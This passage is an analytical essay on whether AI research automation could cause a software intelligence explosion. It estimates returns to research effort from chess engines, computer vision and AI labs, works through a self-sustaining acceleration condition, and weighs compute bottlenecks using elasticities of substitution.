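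Dividing efficiency growth of 55 per cent a year by test growth of 23 per cent a year gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. At the fitted value, effort growing by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year in the long run. The rest of the 55 per cent can be explained without a high r. With a λ as low as 0.39, progress depends heavily on accumulated work, and a young engine with many improvements still to find would have advanced quickly even on a constant number of tests. Simple division attributes all of that progress to the growth in testing. The leap in 2020 also raised the average growth rate of efficiency.

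The fitted r is just over one standard error below 1. If the errors are roughly normal, the 90 per cent interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.07, so r could still be above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study for general readers, treats the chess result as weak evidence against runaway improvement in AI, provided AI research resembles chess programming.

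Volunteers may run more tests when the engine seems close to a breakthrough. If so, progress increases effort as well as the reverse, which could bias the estimated returns. Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes effort without affecting progress by any other route. A company that donated servers for its own tax reasons might provide one. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but did not find a convincing one, and they say the bias could go in either direction.

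The other concern is that each test takes computing power as well as labour, because a person proposes the change and computers then test it. The Stockfish project reported in its version 16 notes that Fishtest had tens of thousands of processor cores, and its developers wrote in the Stockfish 17.1 announcement that the reliable availability of testing resources was key to progress. The estimated λ therefore describes a mixture of labour and computing power, and is little help in predicting what 50 times as many programmers would achieve on the same machines.

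Later work using the number has not always taken this into account. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes a λ of about 0.4 from the chess engine Stockfish and describes it as the exponent on human labour. It multiplies this by 0.35 to account for how extra research spending turns into extra labour, which gives an exponent on spending of 0.14. Its r of 1.25, however, is a rough figure for several kinds of software and is well above the estimate for chess.

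### Bayesian estimates from one growth rate

Most kinds of software have no record like Stockfish's. Often the only figure available is an average rate of improvement over a decade or two. Many combinations of λ and β fit a single growth rate perfectly, so maximum likelihood does not give a unique estimate.

Bayesian estimation gets around this by starting with a prior, which describes how plausible each combination of values is before looking at the data. A computer then weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed growth, producing a revised distribution called the posterior. The prior strongly affects the posterior when there is little data, but it stops mattering when there is plenty, and the answer approaches the maximum likelihood estimate.

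Erdil and colleagues deliberately used vague priors, giving λ and β each a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from about 0.08 to 12.7. This implies a range for r from 0.027 to 37.5. They then applied the method to four fields: computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, using the research catalogue OpenAlex.

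| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r by division | Median r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

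Every median is above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. Epoch AI describes none of the four as significantly above 1, which seems inconsistent with that interval unless Epoch AI used a stricter standard.

The SAT figure is the least well supported. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time rather than measuring it. They combined the conventional two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in the abstract of a paper on SAT solvers that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The high r also depends on slow growth in effort. The division estimate implies that the number of authors rose by only about 8 per cent a year, compared with about 64 per cent in computer vision. Counting only the people who write the leading solvers might give a different growth rate, and therefore a different r.

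Each row of the table uses a single average growth rate for efficiency. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that with only an average, the analyst has to assume that progress was steady. A single average also leaves no data to check the model against. The intervals include only the uncertainty that remains if the Jones law is right, so they are of little value if the law describes these fields badly.

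Even vague priors can influence the result. The calculation needs a starting guess for how fast efficiency was improving, and Erdil and colleagues based theirs on what steady growth in both series would imply. They call this choice quite significant because, with only one growth rate as evidence, the method tends to attribute progress much slower than the guess partly to a low r. The choice may also help explain why the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are so close to the results of simple division.

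The figures for the four fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision figure measures the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. Neither exactly measures how much research AI systems can do on a given stock of chips, so comparing these values of r with 1 is only approximate.

Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight because it has by far the best data. This makes statistical sense, since researchers can detect a bad model with 255 readings but not with one. But better data does not make a volunteer chess project more similar to an AI laboratory than computer vision research is, and the chess estimate lies at the very bottom of the computer vision interval.

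### Why a sudden rise in effort depends on λ

A good estimate of r is enough to project the trend if effort keeps growing smoothly. If effort grows by 5 per cent a year and r is 0.27, efficiency eventually grows by about 1.4 per cent a year, whatever the value of λ. After a 50-fold jump in effort, however, the path of efficiency also depends on λ. The following pairs of exponents all match the US growth rates exactly and have the same r. In each case, effort jumps 50-fold and then stays level.

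| λ | β | Growth in A just after the jump | Gain in A over the first year | Time until growth is back to 1.41 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 70 per cent a year | 42 per cent | 19 years |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 10 per cent a year | 9.6 per cent | 33 years |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.1 per cent a year | 2.1 per cent | 63 years |

A rises about 2.9-fold in every row by the end of the period in the last column. In the first year, though, the gain in the top row is 20 times the gain in the bottom row, and the historical record is almost no use for choosing between them. The single-growth-rate estimates are no more useful. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, so a 50-fold rise in effort would multiply the rate of progress by between 3 and about 17 billion. The Stockfish value of 0.39 gives a factor of 4.6, or between 3.4 and 6.3 if λ is one standard error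 lower or higher.

Economists have estimated λ, the exponent on research effort, in many other settings. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, by Besiroglu and colleagues, lists earlier estimates for the United States and groups of countries, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. With those exponents, a 50-fold increase in effort would speed up progress between 1.5-fold and 28-fold. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, a meta-analysis of published estimates, Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average of about 0.2, which implies a 2.2-fold speedup. They also found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured effort by labour and in those that used instruments to separate cause from effect. Both features make a study more relevant to AI laboratories, so 0.2 is probably too low for them, but we can't tell from the average by how much.

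Even a well-measured λ comes from records in which effort changed gradually. As Ho and Whitfill point out, the Jones law does not limit how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it allows almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can contribute, so a huge increase in effort cannot produce an immediate leap. But its parameters are harder to estimate than those of the Jones law, and the existing records already contain too little data to estimate the Jones parameters precisely.

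## Apply the calculation to AI algorithms

To estimate r for AI, an analyst needs to know how fast the algorithms have improved and how fast the research effort behind them has grown. Published estimates of algorithmic improvement range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Estimates of the growth in effort vary less, but they leave out many of the people and machines that contributed. Whether r comes out above or below 1 depends largely on which two estimates the analyst uses.

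### How fast the algorithms have improved

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, collects measurements from several branches of AI. Most of these measurements are of savings in computing power.

| Task | Period | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Training image recognition | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Running image recognition | 2012–2017 | 15 months |
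| Training machine translation | a shorter period | 4 to 6 months |
| Training on the board game Go | a shorter period | 4 months |
| Training on the video game Dota | a shorter period | 25 days |
| Training language models | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Running language models, by cost | since November 2021 | 3.6 months |

OpenAI measured the first five rows, and its figures for translation and games are rougher than those for images. Epoch AI's estimate for training language models has a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. It understates progress because it leaves out gains that come after a model's main training, such as those from fine-tuning the model or connecting it to tools. The last row overstates progress because the cost of running a model also falls when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. Forethought settled on about six months for both training and running,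 or a fourfold gain each year.

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates for language models. Epoch AI's eight-month figure, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024, equals roughly a tripling each year. It covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also studied pretraining and found growth of 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated growth of 3.5 times a year for the entire process of building a model.

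The highest figure, 10 times a year, also covers the entire process. Cunningham and colleagues take it from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Anson Ho wrote in February 2026 for a newsletter of informal and opinionated pieces. Differences in coverage may explain why this figure is higher than 3, but not why it is higher than 3.5. Recent growth is also hard to measure because laboratories have published little about training compute since 2024.

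### Forethought's range for r

Forethought measures r against cumulative research effort, so its r matches the r of the Jones law when λ is 1. It started from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and gave most weight to computer vision, where the median is about 1.4. It also mentions a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI that suggested an equal or higher value for language models.

Forethought also made a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. Across many classes of problem with large datasets, the median algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of American programming jobs rose about 12-fold and computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold, or about 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though the formula strictly requires dividing the logarithms, which gives about 3.6. Few working programmers design new algorithms,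 so these counts are a poor measure of the effort that produced the gains. Forethought doesn't put much trust in the result either.

Forethought then adjusts r upward twice. The gains from better training methods multiply with those from better fine-tuning and from techniques that make a finished model run faster, and it thinks counting these could raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new capabilities, which efficiency measurements partly miss, might raise r by another factor of two. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4. It points out that this would still be no higher than r for hardware, which Davidson had earlier estimated at about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022.

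Both factors of two are judgments, and they may overlap. Forethought notes that laboratories often use a more efficient training method to build a more capable model for the same money, so some progress could be counted twice in r. The people who work on fine-tuning and tools also belong in the effort series. If their numbers grew in proportion to what they achieved, including both the people and their achievements would leave r nearly unchanged.

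Forethought then lowered its best guess to a range of about 0.5 to 2, because it was asking whether AI systems could keep speeding up their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. Past progress took place while computing power was growing, and each new scale of hardware may have made new easy improvements available.

Those two ends imply very different futures. If AI systems take over all the research, the first doubling of software might then take a month, which is at the fast end of Forethought's rough expectation. With an r of 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, so software would become eight times better in seven months and the next doubling would take another eight. With an r of 2, each doubling would be faster than the last, and the whole series would finish in about three and a half months unless some limit intervened. Progress can still be fast for a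 while when r is below 1. At 0.7, Forethought calculates a gain of about 30-fold in a little under a year, which is perhaps comparable to what the most advanced systems now gain each year from software, hardware and spending together.

The time needed to train new models could also slow progress. Forethought expects this to delay an acceleration more than prevent it, since laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. Forethought concludes that a software-driven acceleration on fixed hardware is reasonably likely if nobody acts to stop it, but that confidence either way would be misplaced.

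The calculation so far treats better software as if it supplied more researchers, though much of the gain would probably come from smarter ones. In a later Forethought model, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden convert gains in ability into equivalent numbers of researchers, so a gain that speeds up research as much as tripling the staff counts as a tripling. This lets them use evidence about how much more the best human researchers achieve than average ones. But they have to assume that gains in ability beyond the human range are worth as much as gains within it, which no historical field can test.

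### How fast effort has grown

A count of researchers leaves out the computing power they use. To include it, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth rates of its inputs, with each input weighted by its share of spending:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Here L is human researchers, E is experimental compute, and K is the computing power used to run AI systems that do research. For each input, S is its share of the research budget and g is its growth rate.

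The calculation uses spending shares as elasticities. A laboratory that spends its budget well shifts money between salaries and chips until the last dollar spent on either buys the same amount of progress. At that point, an input that takes up 60 per cent of the budget has an elasticity of 0.6. If the laboratory misjudges its needs, the shares still reflect its beliefs about them.

Analysts could instead subtract the rise in input prices from the growth of total research spending. But computing power gets cheaper every year while salaries don't, and nobody has built a price index for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish one along with their budgets.

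Ho and Whitfill applied the weighted average to OpenAI for the years 2022 to 2025. They express growth rates in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 means tripling each year.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on computing power | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| Efficiency of training language models | 1.1 | 3-fold |

They put the share of computing power in the budget at 0.59 to 0.75, with a central value of 0.67. At the central value, effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Across their range of shares, r varies only from 0.93 to 0.99.

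A second estimate used the number of published papers on language processing and deep learning as the measure of effort. Its central value was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and its entire 90 per cent interval lay above 1. Both estimates are for the same technology, but the result depends, as with chess engines, on where the analyst draws the boundary of the field.

Ho and Whitfill doubt both measures. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other branches of AI, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers in a neural network. Language models use them routinely, but the idea came in large part from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's own staff and chips is also too narrow, because the company builds on academic research. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including universities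 would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill don't know by how much, partly because nobody has a good record of academic computing power.

They have similar doubts about the measure of progress. Progress may have sped up recently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a long-run average would hide this. If progress is instead measured by how intelligent the systems are, rather than by how much training compute better algorithms save, it may have been much slower, which would lower r.

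A further correction applies if the stock of chips stops growing. Epoch AI warned in its summary of the chess study that a model that includes only labour overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments matter and software can't greatly reduce the compute they need. Ho and Whitfill's simplest version of this correction multiplies r by labour's share of the budget, about a third, which lowers 0.96 to 0.32 and leaves all their other central estimates below 1 too. Forethought's correction for fixed hardware is smaller, halving r.

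### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Even a reliable r would settle the matter only if research effort rose in step with algorithmic efficiency. In practice, a more efficient algorithm first has to produce a more capable AI system, and that system has to contribute more to research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three factors:

returns to research effort × response of effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

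When the product exceeds 1, a higher A raises A's growth rate, even with the number of people and chips held fixed. This is called self-sustaining acceleration.

The condition follows from the Jones law. Let ε be the product of the last two factors, so that one per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by ε per cent. Effort is then proportional to A^ε, so the law makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λε−β). The growth rate rises with A if λε > β, or equivalently if rε > 1. The simpler rule, r > 1, applies when doubling A doubles effort.

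The first factor, r, is the ratio of two growth rates, as before. The second, an elasticity, is how much more research a laboratory gets done when it has a better AI system. It is the hardest of the three to measure. The third is how much more capable a system becomes when its algorithms improve and its training compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, which lets them use the well-studied relationship between compute and capability. That assumption may fail if some algorithms work better at large scale.

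They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places results from many tests on a single scale. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so a quantity's elasticity with respect to capability is approximately its proportional change per index point. The choice of unit doesn't affect the conclusion, because a different scale would change the second and third factors in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

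The condition leaves out the revenue that better AI brings in. Higher revenue lets a company buy more chips, which adds further feedback loops to the model and makes acceleration easier. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calibration because they expect them to work more slowly.

### The calibration

For r, Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency and research effort both to triple each year, so

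r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Ho and colleagues estimate a tripling for pretraining. For research effort, Cunningham and colleagues cite annual growth by a factor of two to three in laboratory staff and about 3.3 in the computing power of AI chips. They leave out the computing power used to run AI systems as researchers because they have no figures for what laboratories spend on it.

These inputs don't match well. The efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022 or 2023. The staff counts include employees who do no research, and the chip figure covers AI computing worldwide instead of experiments at the leading laboratories. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI are closer to what the formula requires and also give an r near 1, but they are only a partial check because they are based on much the same efficiency estimate.

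For the third factor, a regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute gives about 6.5. Doubling either compute or algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points, and tripling either adds about 7. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate from a simple regression may include some of the effect of better algorithms, which would make 6.5 too high.

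With these two values, the condition becomes

1 × (response of effort to capability) × 6.5 > 1

Research effort therefore has to rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each ECI point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

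Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how large the response has been. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives

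ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent a point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, well short of 1. Put differently, when the algorithms become three times as efficient, the better AI that results raises research effort by a factor of about 1.9, and it would need to raise it by a factor of 3.

### The fourfold uplift

The figure of 9 per cent rests on a survey in which Anthropic employees estimated their own productivity gains, conducted for the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, another of the company's models. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and these respondents worked for the tool's maker. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely to be an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2 to 4 per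 cent per point.

The two parts of the calculation also refer to different models. The fourfold gain came from people using Mythos Preview, but the 16-point difference is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the calculation divides the gain by too few points and overstates the response per point, and if it scores lower, the calculation understates it.

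A bigger problem is that productivity at human tasks isn't the same as research effort, because Anthropic's engineers still need chips for their experiments. Suppose labour makes up a third of the research budget, as in Ho and Whitfill's central estimate, and that making each person four times as productive has the same effect as employing four times as many people. Effort then rises by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times, which is only 3 per cent a point. Output measures have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if every line counted as research effort, an eightfold gain over 16 points would be 13 per cent a point, still below the threshold.

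These corrections all make the current loop look weaker, but an average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the uplift reached only 1.5 times after the first 11 points and climbed to four times over the last five. The response over those five would be about 20 per cent per point, above the threshold, even though the average over all 16 is still 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The survey measures roughly how far AI assistance had come by early 2026, but not how steeply it was rising.

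They also suggest a way to estimate the response without surveys. If AI researchers contribute in proportion to their number times their capability raised to the power γ, the response of effort equals γ multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running them. A 2023 study of how training compute trades off against running compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. At the higher value, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers for the response to reach 0.15. At the lower value, it would have to spend roughly the whole budget. Laboratories don't publish this share. The calculation is only a rough check, because the study is old and γ combines results for different tasks and models, but like the survey, it suggests that the threshold was a long way off.

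### How the verdict depends on the growth rates

The value of r is as uncertain as the response of effort. The table below varies only the growth of algorithmic efficiency, assuming that effort triples each year and the capability response is 6.5. The last column shows the uplift over 16 points needed to meet the condition.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Response needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
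|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 0.42 | about 790-fold |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 0.18 | 19-fold |
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1 | 0.15 | 12-fold |
| 3.5 times | Entire process | 1.14 | 0.13 | 9-fold |
| 10 times | Entire process, informal estimate | 2.1 | 0.07 | 3.2-fold |

In the first four rows, a fourfold uplift is far from enough. In the last row, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent per point, so a response of 9 per cent is enough. The conclusion changes once efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year.

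The uncertainty within a single study matters too. The 95 per cent interval for the eight-month doubling time runs from 5 to 14 months, or growth of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. If effort tripled each year, r could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.5. This range includes values above and below 1, but none high enough to meet the full condition with a response of 9 per cent.

An analyst who adopts the tenfold figure should also reconsider the growth of effort. The figure covers the whole process of building a model, so the effort counted must include everyone who works on any part of it and all the computing power they use. The figure is also the most recent estimate, and research effort has been changing quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

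Slightly faster growth in research effort would reverse the result. With efficiency growing tenfold and a response of 9 per cent, the condition fails if effort grows more than about 3.7 times a year. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's effort was already growing about 3.2 times a year before the surge in AI coding. If running AI researchers takes up a tenth of the budget and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, effort grows 4.3-fold, r falls from 2.1 to about 1.6, and the product of the three factors is 0.9. The tenth is invented, since nobody outside the laboratories knows the real share.

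The formula also assumes steady growth, which a 100-fold surge in one input violates. Gains from a sudden rise in effort may take a while to appear, so dividing this year's efficiency growth by this year's effort growth could underestimate r.

The lower estimates don't rule out acceleration. The tenfold estimate would show that acceleration has begun only if efficiency were growing about as fast as the highest estimate, effort were growing no faster than about 3.7 times a year, and self-reported uplift were a fair measure of research effort. All three could be true, but the last seems unlikely. The evidence up to mid-2026 therefore suggests that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, though how quickly it was strengthening is much less certain.

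### Tasks that only people can do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) adds a condition that historical estimates of r can't capture. In its model, better technology increases the effective computing power available to AI researchers and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The number of people is fixed, so the remaining human tasks can limit the pace of research.

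The model denotes the first effect by η, the elasticity of effective compute with respect to technology. The second is μ/(1 − σ), where μ is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks as technology improves, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily abundant work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. In the long run, research capacity grows with technology at the smaller of the two rates. Allowing for duplication and for ideas getting harder to find, the growth rate of technology keeps rising only if

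(λ/β) × min(η, μ/(1 − σ)) > 1

Suppose that λ/β is 1.5 and η is 1. The model easily passes the test on efficiency alone. But if μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the second term is 0.4, the product is 0.6 and progress slows down. A laboratory in this position would gain little from making its AI researchers cheaper to run, because the work it still had to give to people would cause the delay. With the same σ, μ would have to exceed one third for the model to pass.

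Forethought avoids this problem by starting from AI systems that can already do every research task. Cunningham and colleagues include it in how strongly effort responds to capability, and that response can fall as human work becomes the scarce input. Past growth in efficiency and effort cannot be used to estimate μ directly, because people did nearly all the research for most of the period on record.

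## Separate the effect of labour from the effect of compute

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI labour can replace human labour but deliberately leaves out the compute that experiments need. A laboratory that automated its research could multiply its labour much faster than its chips. The answer to the 50-fold question therefore depends on how much extra labour can achieve with the same experimental compute.

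We can't separate the effect of labour from the effect of compute using the historical r, because the two grew together. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, both roughly tripled each year. The weighted average of two equal growth rates is the same whatever the weights, so the record fits equally well whether only labour or only compute mattered, and an r of 1 is compatible with either. But if compute were fixed, 50 times as much labour would raise research effort 50-fold if only labour mattered, and not at all if only compute did.

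### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. For experimental compute E and labour L, it gives research effort I as

I = [sE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here E and L are multiples of their present levels, so E, L and I all start at 1. The weight s is the elasticity of effort with respect to compute at that starting point, and 1 − s is the elasticity with respect to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is now between labour and compute rather than between different research tasks.

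- When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Researchers might, for example, choose and design their experiments so well that they need far fewer.
- When σ equals 1, the formula becomes I = E^s L^(1−s), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. More labour always helps, but 50 times as much raises effort only by a factor of 50^(1−s).
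- When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more labour alone runs into a ceiling.

The ceiling arises because the exponent on L is negative when σ is below 1. As L grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero, and with E still at 1, effort approaches s^(σ/(σ−1)). When σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to I = 1/(s/E + (1−s)/L), which is the formula for the speed of a job with two stages. If experiments take up two thirds of a project's time and human work takes up the rest, infinitely fast human work makes the project 1.5 times as fast.

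The next table uses a compute weight of two thirds, close to Ho and Whitfill's central figure for OpenAI.

| σ | Effort with 50 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 times | none |
| 1 | 3.7 times | none |
| 0.9 | 3.1 times | 38 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.49 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

These are multiples of effort. Under the Jones law, the initial pace of progress scales with effort to the power λ, so with a λ of 0.5, the ceiling of 2.6 on effort becomes a ceiling of 1.6 on pace. When σ is below 1, the formula also implies that a cut in labour lowers effort by more than an equal increase raises it.

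Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines what would happen if AI research had the σ that economists find elsewhere. Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, this would cap AI progress at about six times its present speed. Davidson had heard of other estimates from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between about 2 and about 100 times the present speed.

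Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. Most of the estimates also measure short-run responses, before firms have reorganised production around the newly plentiful input, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher. The figures also cover additional workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers, and guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1.

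Davidson concludes that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of an acceleration, but his own formula gives this conclusion weaker support. If labour and compute have equal weights, a thousand times the labour speeds up progress about 32-fold when σ is 1 but only about 10-fold when σ is 0.83. He does allow for such a constraint, putting the chance that software alone multiplies effective training compute by 100,000 within a year at 10 to 40 per cent.

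### What a laboratory's spending reveals

An analyst can estimate the weight s from a laboratory's budget, using the rule that the last dollar buys as much research from either input. Writing p_L and p_E for the prices of the two inputs, this means

(∂I/∂L)/p_L = (∂I/∂E)/p_E

Rearranging this gives

[(∂I/∂L)L] / [(∂I/∂E)E] = p_L L / p_E E

Dividing the top and bottom of the left side by I turns it into the ratio of the two elasticities, and the right side is the ratio of spending on the two inputs. If doubling both inputs doubles effort, the elasticities add up to 1, so each equals its input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this assumption about doubling doesn't restrict the model, because effort has no natural unit and the exponent λ can account for any crowding.

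Suppose a laboratory spends $400 million a year on researchers and $800 million on experimental compute. One per cent more labour costs $4 million, and one per cent more compute costs $8 million. If both additions raised effort by the same amount, the laboratory could save money by running fewer experiments and hiring more people. Its current budget is optimal only if the extra compute raises effort twice as much as the extra labour. If the elasticities sum to one, they are then two thirds for compute and one third for labour.

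The result fails if the laboratory can't buy what it wants at the going price. When chips are in short supply, another dollar of compute may be worth much more than another dollar of salary, in which case compute's share of spending understates its importance.

The weight given to labour also depends on whose budget is used to estimate it. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) used cost shares from American industry statistics in a Cobb-Douglas model of AI progress. Labour received about 80 per cent of the value produced in research and development organisations, so the paper gave computing capital an elasticity of only 0.2. With that weight, 50 times the labour would raise effort about 23-fold, compared with 3.7-fold using Ho and Whitfill's figure. Douglas and Verstyuk's model roughly fits decades of papers and patents, but recent machine-learning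 benchmarks improved faster than it predicts. Cost shares from the average research organisation are also a poor guide to laboratories that spend most of their money on chips.

Labour's share of spending is a reliable estimate of its elasticity only for small changes. If σ is 0.7 and labour grows 50-fold, labour's elasticity drops from 0.33 to about 0.09, which an analyst could not predict from a single year's budget. Estimating σ requires data on how laboratories changed their mix of labour and compute as relative prices changed.

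### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first such estimate for AI laboratories. They covered DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies

ln(E/L) = constant + σ ln(wage / price of compute)

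The coefficient on relative prices is therefore σ. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers and σ is 0.7, the laboratory buys five times as much compute per researcher, and its compute spending per dollar of salary halves. If σ is 2, it buys 100 times as much compute per researcher, and its compute spending per dollar of salary rises tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu's data were patchy. Headcounts came from the company database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices were the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They had no record of research compute over time, so they divided each company's training compute by three, the ratio of training to research spending that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in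 2024.

The regression has two versions. One treats total research compute as the input that labour works with. The other replaces it with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest training runs. That number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, so it falls if training runs grow faster than research compute.

| Sample or method | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
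|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In the main estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes if compute is measured by total compute, but almost perfect complements if it is measured by near-frontier experiments. In the second case, more labour achieves almost nothing without more experiments. The elasticity of substitution (σ) in that case is estimated at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model does not allow negative values.

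The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger, and laboratories respond by buying 380 times as much compute per researcher. The same purchases give two values of σ. If we count compute, a tenfold fall in price produces a 380-fold rise in quantity, so σ is 2.58. If we count experiments at the new frontier scale, the price relative to a salary rises 100-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher falls only to 38% of its earlier level, so σ is 0.21.

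Whitfill and Wu don't choose firmly between the versions. The data for total compute are better, but adding training compute to the regression changed σ drastically, and if that version were right, σ should not have changed. A different way of calculating compute prices also lowers the estimate for total compute to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes, although they describe all their robustness checks as qualitatively similar.

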